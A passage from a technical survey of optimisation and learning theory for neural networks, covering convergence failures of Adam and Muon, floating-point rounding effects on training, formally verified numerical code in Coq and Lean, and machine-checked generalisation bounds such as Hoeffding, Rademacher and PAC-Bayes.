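which approaches x² as ε shrinks. At x = 1 the error is about 0.0004 for ε = 0.1 and 0.000004 for ε = 0.01, but the output weights grow from 400 to 40,000. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, proved that no finite parameters fit such data exactly if there are enough training points in general position. Their theorem covers every polynomial of degree two or more and smooth activations such as softplus, tanh and GELU. If the network is large enough and its starting loss is low enough, gradient flow sends the parameters to infinity while the loss goes to zero.

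This follows from a more general theorem about gradient flow on tame losses of smooth networks, which shows that the parameters either converge to a stationary point or go to infinity. Unlike most of the earlier results, the theorem does not assume that the parameters stay bounded. Kranz and colleagues could not extend it to gradient descent or SGD because they could not control the curvature far from the origin. In their experiments with SGD and Adam, the parameters did grow as the loss fell.

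Weight decay guarantees that a minimum exists, but it changes the loss, and the new minimum generally fits the training data less closely. ReLU networks do not need weight decay for this purpose when the target is a polynomial, because some finite set of parameters already minimizes the original loss.

### Adam

Most large networks train with optimisers that rescale the gradient. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m of recent gradients, and v of their squares. It then moves the parameter by about −η·m/√v. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in these averages. For example, each new gradient g changes v to β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

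The original Adam paper included a convergence proof for convex losses. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found that the proof was wrong. It relied on the effective step size, η/√v, never growing, but v is a running average of squared gradients and can fall after a large gradient has passed. They also constructed simple convex problems on which Adam does not converge to the optimum.

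In one such problem, a single parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradients are 3, −1, −1, repeated forever. These sum to 1 per cycle, so the best point is x = −1. Adam runs with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. After the first few cycles, the gradient of 3 moves x down by about 1.05η, because it also increases v, and Adam divides each gradient by √v. The next two gradients move x up by 0.76η and 0.97η. Each cycle therefore raises x, and Adam ends at x = 1, the worst allowed point.

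With β₂ = 0.999, v stays close to the average squared gradient, 11/3, and each cycle lowers x by about 0.52η, as it should. Reddi and colleagues chose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂, but people who train networks can adjust β₂ to suit the problem. Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on a given finite data set, unmodified Adam reduces the gradient to a low level if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is below √β₂. The gradient falls to zero if the sampling noise shrinks to zero with it.

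When the noise persists, fixed values of β₁ and β₂ leave a bias that shrinking the steps does not remove. Steffen Dereich and Arnulf Jentzen showed in 2024 that Adam then follows the average direction of its rescaled steps, which they call the Adam vector field. For suitable convex problems, Adam converges to a point where this field is zero. This point is generally not a stationary point of the loss, because rescaling reduces the influence of rare large gradients.

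### Muon

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024, and developers have since used it for large language models such as Kimi and DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and factors M as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strengths of the different directions. It then moves the weights along −UVᵀ, which gives all directions the same strength. If M is diagonal, the rule replaces every nonzero entry with its sign.

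Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, used this special case to construct a counterexample. (A Lipschitz function is one whose slope is bounded.) Let a and b be two diagonal entries of the weight matrix, and let the loss be

½|a + b| + |a − b|

with its minimum at a = b = 0. If a is larger than b, the slope is positive in a and negative in b, whatever the sign of a + b. Without momentum, Muon lowers a and raises b by the same amount. If b is larger, it does the opposite. In both cases a + b stays the same. From a = 2 and b = 1 the sum remains 3 and the loss never falls below 1.5, unless a step happens to make a and b exactly equal. No schedule of step sizes fixes this.

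Parshakova and colleagues proved that almost every starting point fails on a loss of this form when the momentum parameter is below ½. For larger parameters, they proved that some starting points fail if the step sizes are fixed in advance and never increase.

Parshakova and colleagues also found a repair called error feedback. The program stores the difference between the intended step and the actual step, and adds it to the next one. The modified method converges on all convex Lipschitz functions, but in experiments it did worse than ordinary Muon at training an image classifier and a language model with 206 million parameters. They conclude that this class of functions is a poor model of the problems on which Muon succeeds, and that its success more plausibly depends on smoothness. That is a reasonable reading, but the edge of stability shows that smoothness alone does not justify the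 step sizes people use.

Muon can miss the minimum of a smooth loss too. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) studies the average of (θ − X)² over random data X, which is smallest when θ equals the mean of X. When θ is a single number, Muon's steps have nearly the same length whatever the size of the gradient. Without momentum and with one example per step, θ settles where upward and downward steps are equally frequent, which is near the median. If X is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, the mean is 1 but θ settles near 0. Averages over larger batches are less skewed, so the error shrinks as the batch grows.

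They proved that Muon fails to converge to the mean for almost every batch size if the data are skewed. They also proved a positive result that covers quadratic losses and logistic regression with weight decay. For batches of size M and suitably shrinking step sizes η_n, the average squared distance to the minimum after n steps is at most

C·(1/M + η_n)

for some constant C. Ordinary SGD does not need the 1/M term.

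With exact gradients there is no sampling bias. Beretti, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer*, determined how fast several optimisers converge once they are close to a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Let χ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With the best constant step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by about (χ − 1)/(χ + 1) in the worst case. RMSprop, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, has the same rate. For momentum, Adam and Muon, with the momentum parameter matched to χ, the factor is

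(√χ − 1)/(√χ + 1)

For χ = 100 the two factors are 0.98 and 0.82, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps with the first and 35 with the second. Muon gets this rate because practical versions add a small constant when they normalise M, which makes Muon behave like ordinary momentum once the gradients are small compared with that constant. The theorem does not describe the much longer part of training before that.

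### Runs that stop on a budget

People usually train for as long as their computing budget allows, as Ji and Telgarsky note. A theorem about the limit of infinitely many steps implies nothing definite about such a finite run. For instance, a finite list of step sizes neither satisfies nor violates the Robbins-Monro conditions, because one can extend it to an infinite sequence that does either.

Training for a finite number of steps also makes some failures harmless. On the loss e^(−w), gradient descent with η = 1 starting from w = 0 sends w to infinity, but too slowly to cause trouble on a computer. After a million steps w is only about 14, and after a trillion it is about 28.

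Finite-time bounds apply to a run of known length, but they can be very loose. Suppose the loss of the VGG network starts at 2.3, the cross-entropy of a network that gives ten classes equal probability. With L = 2227.6 and η = 1/L, the bound 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK) on the smallest squared gradient is 31 after 329 steps and takes about a million steps to reach 0.01. The actual run finished after 329 steps with η = 0.16, which is too large for the bound to apply.

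Other results hold at every step but do not give a usable number. Do and colleagues proved a bound for Muon that contains a constant C, but their theorem does not give C's value. The rates that Beretti and colleagues proved also contain an unspecified constant and apply only within an unspecified distance of the minimum. Deciding whether 10,000 steps are enough requires these values.

In a proof assistant, proving that a constant exists is separate from proving a formula for it. The Coq proof for the perceptron established only that some number of passes is enough, and the later Isabelle proof supplied the bound (R/γ)². Once a classifier has finished training, an easier way to get a guarantee is to run it once over the training data and count its mistakes, as the perceptron certifier does. This works at any step size, with any optimiser, and whether or not the loss has a minimum.

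## From real-number theorems to the program that runs

The theorems so far describe updates with real numbers, but training programs use floating-point numbers. These have the form ±m·2^e, where m has a fixed number of binary digits. The common float32 format has 24, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format used for many large models, has 8. After each operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number it can store. This changes the result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million in float32 and 0.4% in bfloat16.

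Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In float32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units and may add the terms in a different order from a simple loop. Some GPU routines change the order from run to run. The theorems about sums in TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* therefore apply to one specified order of additions.

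Numbers can also become too large to represent. In float32, e⁸⁹ overflows to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to everything computed from it. Programs avoid this in softmax by subtracting the largest score from all the scores before taking exponentials. The mathematical function stays the same, but the program no longer performs the operations in the textbook formula.

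Such differences can invalidate a proof. TorchLean's *BugZoo* cites a 2020 paper in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to refute robustness claims that verifiers had established for trained networks.

### How an error in the gradient enters the bound

Convergence proofs can tolerate some error. Suppose the program computes g_k = ∇f(w_k) + e_k, where the error e_k is never longer than ε, and let η ≤ 1/L. The descent lemma gives

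f(w_{k+1}) ≤ f(w_k) − η⟨∇f(w_k), g_k⟩ + (η/2)‖g_k‖²

Since ‖e_k‖² = ‖g_k‖² − 2⟨∇f(w_k), g_k⟩ + ‖∇f(w_k)‖², the right side equals

f(w_k) − (η/2)‖∇f(w_k)‖² + (η/2)‖e_k‖²

Adding this up over K steps and dividing by ηK/2 gives

average of ‖∇f(w_k)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK) + ε²

With L = 10, η = 0.1, f₀ − f* = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound after a million steps is 0.0001 + 0.0001, where the second term is ε². More steps shrink only the first term. A smaller step size lowers the floor from sampling noise but not ε², because rounding errors need not average out. For example, the gradient of 5w² at w = 0.001 is 0.01. If the rounding error there is −0.01, the computed gradient is zero and training stops.

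*On Verification*, from Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4, describes a Lean proof of the one-step version, that a step with a sufficiently accurate gradient still lowers the loss. The Lean development also proves an explicit smoothness constant for a linear classifier.

### Updates that vanish

Even when the gradient is exact, rounding can erase the update. On the loss 5(w − 2)² with η = 0.0003, the gradient at w = 1 is −10, so gradient descent should add 0.003 to w. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, so 1.003 rounds back to 1 and w never moves.

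The bound above covers this case too. If rounding shifts the new parameters by r, this is equivalent to a gradient error of length ‖r‖/η. In bfloat16, rounding can shift a parameter between 1 and 2 by up to 0.0039, which with η = 0.001 is equivalent to a gradient error of 3.9. In float32, the equivalent error is at most about 0.00006.

Smaller steps therefore make the problem worse. The Robbins-Monro conditions require step sizes that shrink towards zero, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Unless something overflows, every update eventually becomes smaller than half the gap to the next number and is lost to rounding. The iterates then settle at one point, as they would under a convergence theorem, but the gradient there can be large.

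The usual remedy is mixed precision, which computes most of the gradient in a 16-bit format but uses more memory to keep the main copy of the parameters in float32. Stochastic rounding avoids the extra copy by choosing randomly between the two nearest representable numbers, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, it rounds 1.003 up to 1.0078125 with probability 0.384 and down to 1 otherwise.

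Rounding then acts like sampling noise. Take a single parameter that stays between 1 and 2, where the gap s between neighbouring numbers is 0.0078, and suppose its gradient g is exact. The rounding error of an update of size η|g| has variance at most sη|g|. Putting this into the descent lemma gives

average of g² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK) + Ls·(average of |g|)

where the averages also run over the random rounding. With L = 10, the typical gradient eventually falls to about Ls = 0.08 or below, whatever the step size. Rounding to nearest with η = 0.001 can leave it stuck at 3.9.

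### Theorems about training with rounding

*On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) analyses why gradient descent stagnates in low precision. It proposes two random rounding rules whose deliberate bias points downhill on average, and proves that they typically speed up convergence on convex losses. *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method with Stochastic Fixed-point Rounding* (Xia, Hochstenbach and Massei, 2023) extends the approach to losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, using fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. The convergence rate it guarantees is faster than the one guaranteed for unbiased rounding.

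*Perturbed Iterate SGD for Lipschitz Continuous Loss Functions with Numerical Error* proves convergence for losses with kinks, even with errors in both the sampled gradient and the step. The convergence is to a Clarke stationary point, where some weighted average of nearby gradients is zero. For a linear model, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) gives an exact formula for how the spread of the parameters changes from step to step, and proves that the spread is never smaller with stochastic rounding than with exact arithmetic.

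The result closest to practice concerns Adam. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, bounded the average squared gradient for smooth losses with bounded sampled gradients. Their main theorems cover Adam without momentum, with rounding only in the parameter update. Stochastic rounding and rounding to nearest both add a term to the bound that is proportional to the gap between neighbouring numbers. This term is twice as large for rounding to nearest, which also adds a term inversely proportional to the learning rate. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that rounding to nearest performs worse, but it also did worse in their experiments, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better.

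| Parameters | bfloat16, stochastic rounding | Mixed precision | bfloat16, rounding to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 |
| 6.7 billion | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 |

The largest model trained 54% faster than with PyTorch's automatic mixed precision, but only 3% faster than with a leaner mixed-precision scheme. Stochastic rounding needed higher learning rates to perform this well. In a toy problem where the learning rate decayed to a very low value, it averaged 7700 steps, compared with 4600 in float32.

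Real chips only approximate the stochastic rounding rule in the theorems. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing the exact rounding probabilities requires the exact result of each operation, which is usually unavailable. Graphcore's chips, for example, first round the result normally to float32 and then round it again at random. The final value therefore equals the float32 number on average, rather than the exact result.

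### The verified Jacobi method

For a simpler algorithm, a machine-checked proof already connects convergence theory to a working program. The Jacobi method solves a system of linear equations Ax = b by repeatedly solving each equation for one unknown, with the previous values of the others. For the equations

4u + v = 9 and u + 3v = 5

the updates are u ← (9 − v)/4 and v ← (5 − u)/3. Starting from (0, 0), they give (2.25, 1.67), (1.83, 0.92) and (2.02, 1.06), and approach the solution (2, 1). When A is symmetric, as it is here, the method is a form of gradient descent on the function ½xᵀAx − bᵀx. Each unknown has its own step size, which is 1 divided by its diagonal entry in A.

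In exact arithmetic, the method converges if A is strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that the absolute value of each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. *Formalization of Asymptotic Convergence for Stationary Iterative Methods* (2022) had already verified convergence in exact arithmetic using Coq. But Kellison, Tekriwal and colleagues point out in *Towards Verified Rounding Error Analysis for Stationary Iterative Methods* that rounding errors can prevent a program from converging as its algorithm should.

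Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues, in *Verified Correctness, Accuracy, and Convergence of a Stationary Iterative Linear Solver*, closed this gap in 2023. They wrote a C program, a model of it in Coq with floating-point numbers and another with real numbers. One proof shows that the C program computes what the floating-point model does, apart from details such as the sign of a zero. Another compares the two models. If d_k is the largest error in any unknown after k steps, then

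d_{k+1} ≤ ρd_k + δ

where ρ is the exact method's convergence factor, raised slightly to allow for rounding, and δ is a bound on the rounding error added in one step. Applying this repeatedly gives

d_k ≤ ρ^k d₀ + δ(1 − ρ^k)/(1 − ρ)

In the example the exact factor is 1/3, so rounding contributes only about 1.5δ, however long the program runs.

This bound assumes that no number overflows. To prove that none does, Tekriwal and colleagues derived conditions on A, b, the desired accuracy and the permitted number of steps. A program can check these conditions quickly, and if they hold, the C program reaches the desired accuracy within the permitted steps and without overflow. A weaker theorem covers other inputs. The program may fail to converge on them, but it reports reaching the desired accuracy only when it has.

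The C code has about 60 lines. Connecting it to the floating-point model took about 1,800 lines of proof and a couple of weeks, while the proofs of convergence and accuracy took about 14,000 lines and five person-months. Ruling out overflow took the most time. Published convergence theorems were not strong enough to use, partly because they did not cover numbers too small for the normal format and bounded the wrong quantities. Even skipping the zero entries of A needed justification, because zero times infinity is NaN in floating-point arithmetic.

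### What carries over to training

The Jacobi proof was feasible largely because each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps, so the program stays close to the exact method forever. Network training lacks this property. In the earlier saddle example, y grows by 10% per step near the saddle, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ grows to 0.1 in about 145 steps and can send the run to a different minimum. A proof for networks therefore has to treat each step as a gradient step with some error, as the ε² bound does. That bound requires only that the error in each step be small, so the program doesn't have to stay close to an exact run.

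The Jacobi program also performs its operations in a fixed order and is written in a language that has a formal definition and proof tools in Coq. Neither is usually true of GPU training code.

The division into layers does carry over. Appel (2024) presents it as a general method for numerical programs. One proof bounds the error of the mathematical method, another bounds the rounding error, and a third covers the code. The triangle inequality then bounds the total error by the sum of the first two bounds. This lets someone replace the C program without redoing the convergence proof.

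### TorchLean's separate layers

TorchLean's *Optimization Theory* uses a similar division. It distinguishes the runtime update, which changes the stored parameters, from the ideal update x − ηg(x) in real numbers. A convergence theorem then applies to the ideal update. It assumes that the loss is L-smooth and that its gradient g satisfies

⟨g(x) − g(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖²

for some μ > 0, which strong convexity guarantees. Expanding the square shows that one step multiplies the squared distance between x and y by at most

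q = 1 − 2ημ + η²L²

With μ = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.01, q is 0.99, so repeated steps converge to the minimum.

TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation* describes a proof that the result of a rounded backward pass stays within a computed distance of the ideal gradient. The proof requires a proved error bound for every operation and for the addition that combines contributions to the same component of the gradient. The software now finds many of these bounds automatically, according to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, and a separate theorem bounds the rounding error of a transformer block.

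No theorem yet combines the gradient theorem, the rounding bound and the contraction theorem. *Optimization Theory* describes this as future work. The last step should be easy for strongly convex losses. If each runtime update is within δ of the ideal one, the distance to the minimum satisfies the Jacobi recursion with ρ = √q, and its limit is at most δ/(1 − √q), about 200δ in the example. But the losses of multi-layer networks are not strongly convex, so their combined theorem would need the ε² bound instead.

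TorchLean also includes a model that reproduces float32 bit for bit, including infinities and NaNs, and proofs that connect the model's basic operations to rounded real arithmetic. Programs run very slowly in this model. *TorchLean* reports that one stage of an experiment refining a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in the Lean model. Larger training runs use GPU code from LibTorch, the library underneath PyTorch, and the proofs do not cover that code.

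### Training code printed from a proof

The lean4-mlir project, which accompanies the book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, generates GPU training code from Lean. It represents a backward pass as a tree of operations, such as a matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU mask. One Lean function turns the tree into a mathematical function, and a theorem proves that this function gives the network's exact gradient. Another function prints the same tree as text in StableHLO, a language that machine-learning compilers can read. The project now does this for whole training steps, including the parameter update.

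The printer is a small program, but nobody has proved it correct. A proof would require a formal definition of what StableHLO text means, and none exists. The project instead tests the result with two independent compilers, XLA and IREE. In one comparison, both versions of a small MNIST network started from the same parameters and data, and their first-step losses agreed to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly one float32 rounding error. For a convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their average and spread, agreement was only to about 10⁻⁴ because the compilers added about 100,000 numbers in different orders.

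Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4's *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* reports seven runs in which the printed code trained large networks on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, to within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of reference versions written in JAX.

The project also proved bounds on float32 errors for an MNIST network with 97.8% accuracy, and compared them with measurements:

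| Error | Proved bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| in an output score | 5100 | 0.000016 |
| in the slope of the loss for an output score | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| in a last-layer weight after one step | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The proof assumes that no weight exceeds 0.6, so the bound in the last row is about twice the largest possible weight. It is far too loose for the descent lemma, although the measured error is tiny. The proved bounds are large because they assume the worst case at every operation, and these worst cases compound from layer to layer.

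### What each project takes on trust

In GasStationManager's discussion, Eric Vergo described LEAN_mnist, a working digit-reading network in Lean. He said that its proofs concern a version with real numbers, not the floating-point code, because Lean had no equivalent of Flocq, a Coq library for floating-point proofs that Tekriwal and colleagues used. FloatLib, which TorchLean uses for rounding proofs, has since begun to fill this gap.

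| Project | What its proofs cover | What it trusts without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobi method | convergence, rounding, overflow and the C program | the C compiler, unless it is verified too |
| TorchLean | gradients, rounding under stated assumptions, convergence of the ideal update for strongly convex losses | that the processor's float32 matches the model; LibTorch, CUDA and other GPU code |
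| lean4-mlir | exact gradients and updates, loose float32 bounds for small networks | the meaning of the printed text; XLA or IREE and the software that runs their output; float32 arithmetic beyond the proved bounds |
| LEAN_mnist | three gradient theorems over the real numbers | seven axioms; all floating-point arithmetic; the match between the proofs and the code |

All four also rely on their proof assistant's kernel and on the processor. Programs written in Lean rely on Lean's compiler as well.

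Compilers do have bugs. In July 2025, a bug report to LLVM (2025), a project that develops widely used compiler software, described a program whose output depended on whether one translation step was applied. The program was written in MLIR, the framework on which StableHLO is built. SuperTensor-lean addresses part of this problem. It searches for versions of a network's computation graph that need less computation and checks the result separately with theorems in Lean, so a bug in the search cannot silently change what the network computes.

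## Machine-checked bounds on the error on new data

The convergence theorems concern only the training data, but people train models to use them on new data. Statistical learning theory bounds the error on such data, and proof assistants have checked many of its main theorems.

Most of these theorems assume that every example, meaning an input with its correct answer, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A model's true error is the probability that it gets a new draw from this distribution wrong. Its training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the same fraction for examples kept out of training. Because the distribution is unknown, the theorems bound the true error using the training or test error. They guarantee nothing if the assumption fails, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner after collecting the data.

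### The bound from a test set

Take a finished model with true error p and n test examples that played no part in its training. Let e_i be 1 if the model gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the test error is the average of the e_i. For any s > 0, the test error falls short of p by at least ε exactly when

e^(s(p − e₁)) · … · e^(s(p − e_n)) ≥ e^(snε)

A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Since the examples are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor has an average of at most e^(s²/8), so the probability is at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). The best choice is s = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's inequality:

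P(true error ≥ test error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.015. A network that gets 2% of them wrong therefore has a true error of at most about 3.5%, with 99% confidence, however many parameters it has. Reducing the failure probability δ to one in a billion only raises the margin to 0.032. Halving the margin for the same δ takes four times as many examples.

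The model must not depend on the test examples. If a team tries 1000 models on the same test set and keeps the best, that model's test error may be low by chance. The probability that at least one of the 1000 has a misleading test error is at most 1000 times the probability for a single model, so δ/1000 must replace δ. If the team fixed all 1000 models in advance, the margin grows from 0.015 to 0.024.

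### Counting every possible model

The same argument, called the union bound, also works for the training data. Training picks a model because it does well on the training examples, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to that model directly. But training always ends at some member of the set H of all models that the program can represent, and H does not depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

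true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where |H| is the number of models. A network with k sixteen-bit weights has at most 2^(16k) settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1k. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.30 for 1,000 weights and about 3 for 100,000 weights. No error rate exceeds 1, so the second bound is true but vacuous.

Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved both bounds in Coq and applied them to networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units and was trained on 240,000 examples. One version stored each of its 7,940 weights in 2 bits, and the other used 16 bits per weight. The guarantees have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing.

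| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training data | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy on 40,000 test examples | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Guaranteed true accuracy, from the training data | 77% | 53% |
| Guaranteed true accuracy, from the test data | 91% | 94% |

The 2-bit network is less accurate but has the better guarantee from training data, because there are far fewer possible 2-bit networks. The test set gives a much better guarantee for both networks, so the training bound is mainly useful when there is too little data to set any aside for testing.

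Bagnall and Stewart trained the networks in TensorFlow. Their theorem covers every model in H, so it holds however the network was trained, even if the gradients were wrong or training did not converge. It also holds for a network that has learned nothing, but that network's training error is high. The proof assumes as axioms two textbook inequalities about probability distributions and basic properties of vectors and floating-point numbers. An unverified script counted the correct predictions.

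### Decision stumps and a textbook error

Counting models is useless for an infinite class, even a very simple one. A decision stump labels a number 1 if it is at most some threshold and 0 otherwise. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, give the example of a blood test, where patients have a disease if a protein level is at most an unknown threshold t. The learner takes the highest level among the sick patients in the sample as its estimate. They proved in Lean that its true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

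ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 patients are enough, whatever the distribution of protein levels. The formula in the paper's prose is smaller by one because a vector with index n in its Lean code holds n + 1 examples. A class with such a guarantee for every ε and δ is called PAC learnable, short for "probably approximately correct".

The usual proof picks an interval that ends at t and has probability exactly ε. If any example falls in the interval, so does the estimate, and the learner mislabels only points between the estimate and t, which together have probability at most ε. The probability that all n examples fall outside the interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

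Two standard textbooks give this proof for rectangles instead of stumps, but it needs an interval with probability exactly ε, which may not exist. Suppose the level is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, t = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. An interval from a to t has probability ½ if a ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, so none has probability ¼. The repair is to start the interval at θ, the largest number for which the interval from θ to t has probability at least ε. The interval without θ then has probability at most ε. In the example, θ is 0. If the sample includes a patient with level 0, the estimate is 0, which makes no mistakes. Proving that θ has these two properties was the hardest part of the formal proof, although one textbook that defines θ correctly says this is "not hard to see". The theorem itself was not in doubt, because the textbooks also derive it from more general results.

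### Rademacher complexity

For richer infinite classes, one can measure how well the class fits random noise. Let each function f in the class give the loss of one model on an example x. Take a sample x₁, …, x_n and draw a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1, for each example. The Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is the average, over all choices of signs, of

the largest value of |σ₁f(x₁) + … + σ_nf(x_n)|/n for any f in the class

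For example, on three numbers, with functions whose values are 1 and −1, a single constant function has complexity ½. The stumps have complexity 5/6, because they match six of the eight sign patterns, either exactly or with every sign reversed, and reach only ⅓ on the other two. The class of all functions matches every pattern, so it has complexity 1.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the main theorem in Lean. Let Rad be the complexity averaged over samples, and let no function exceed b in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

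|average of f on the sample − true average of f| ≤ 2·Rad + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

The random signs come from comparing the sample's average with that of a second sample of the same size, instead of with the unknown true average. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples changes the sign of one term in the difference, and both orders are equally likely. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, which puts a random sign on each term. Splitting the result into its two samples gives 2·Rad, which bounds the expected largest deviation. Replacing one example changes the largest deviation by at most 2b/n, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the second term, which accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

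For linear functions w·x, with weights of length at most W and inputs of length at most R, the largest value above is W times the length of (σ₁x₁ + … + σ_nx_n)/n. Averaging the square of this length over the signs cancels all products of different inputs and leaves at most R²/n, so the complexity is at most RW/√n. With R = W = 1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the whole bound is about 0.021, regardless of the number of weights. This bound applies to the model's outputs, and a contraction inequality extends it to a loss that does not change too fast with the output. If W bounds the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their length, the complexity bound grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates in each input.

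### Covering numbers and regression

Sonoda and colleagues also proved a version of Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the complexity of classes that lack such a convenient formula. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within u of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. If no function has a root-mean-square value above c, then for any positive ε below c/2 the complexity is at most

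4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2

This holds for a version of the complexity without the absolute value. The proof uses chaining, which approximates each function in a series of steps, each approximation twice as close as the last. Finer approximations have more candidates, but the steps between them are shorter and fit noise less well. The integral adds up the contributions from all scales.

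Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean centered on a related form of Dudley's theorem. They note that textbooks often omit the theorem's conditions or hide its constant, which is 12√2 in their version. They also proved that (1 + 2R/u)^d balls of radius u are enough to cover a ball of radius R in d dimensions. So if a model's outputs change at most in proportion to changes in its d parameters, √(ln N) grows like √d, and the complexity bound grows like √(d/n).

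Zhang and colleagues mainly apply their work to linear regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ². The average squared difference between the fitted and the noise-free values is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where r is the number of linearly independent inputs. This bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n because the proof considers only functions close to the right one. But they prove only that some constants C₁ and C₂ exist, so a user cannot compute a margin of error from the theorem. The bound also applies to the error at the training inputs, and they refer to a textbook for extending it to new inputs.

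### Events without a probability

All these proofs use the probability that at least one function in the class has a large deviation. If the class is uncountable, this event is a union of uncountably many events and may not be measurable, in which case it has no defined probability. Textbooks usually skip this problem, but a Lean proof has to address it.

Sonoda and colleagues first proved their theorem for countable classes, then extended it to classes whose functions depend continuously on their parameters. Continuity lets a countable subset of the parameters give the same largest deviation as the full set. They could not find the exact conditions for this step in any textbook. Cross-entropy and squared error depend continuously on a network's weights, though the theorem also requires them to be bounded by some b. The error rate does not depend continuously on the weights, because an answer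 can flip from right to wrong as they change. The countable theorem still covers the error rate when the weights are stored as machine numbers.

Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, found that a weaker condition is enough when some model in the class makes no errors. The event only has to differ from a measurable one by a set of probability zero. Gupta proved in Lean that this holds whenever the model's answer is a measurable function of the parameters and the input together. This covers ordinary networks with real-valued weights, including their error rate.

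The measurability condition matters even for extremely simple classes. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Decision stumps have VC dimension 1 because, given two numbers, they can never assign label 1 to the larger and label 0 to the smaller. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that any learner that makes no mistakes on its training data then has the PAC guarantee. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a learner that makes no training mistakes but lacks this guarantee. The construction uses only the standard axioms of set theory, so the theorem is false without some measurability condition.

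Checking such conditions by hand is tedious. In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) automated part of this work by rewriting a random program as a deterministic function of random numbers between 0 and 1. Their tool then builds the proof of measurability from proofs about the individual operations. They used it to verify the stump theorem again.

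### PAC-Bayes bounds

Instead of counting models, PAC-Bayes bounds compare two probability distributions over them. One chooses a distribution P before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards, and makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

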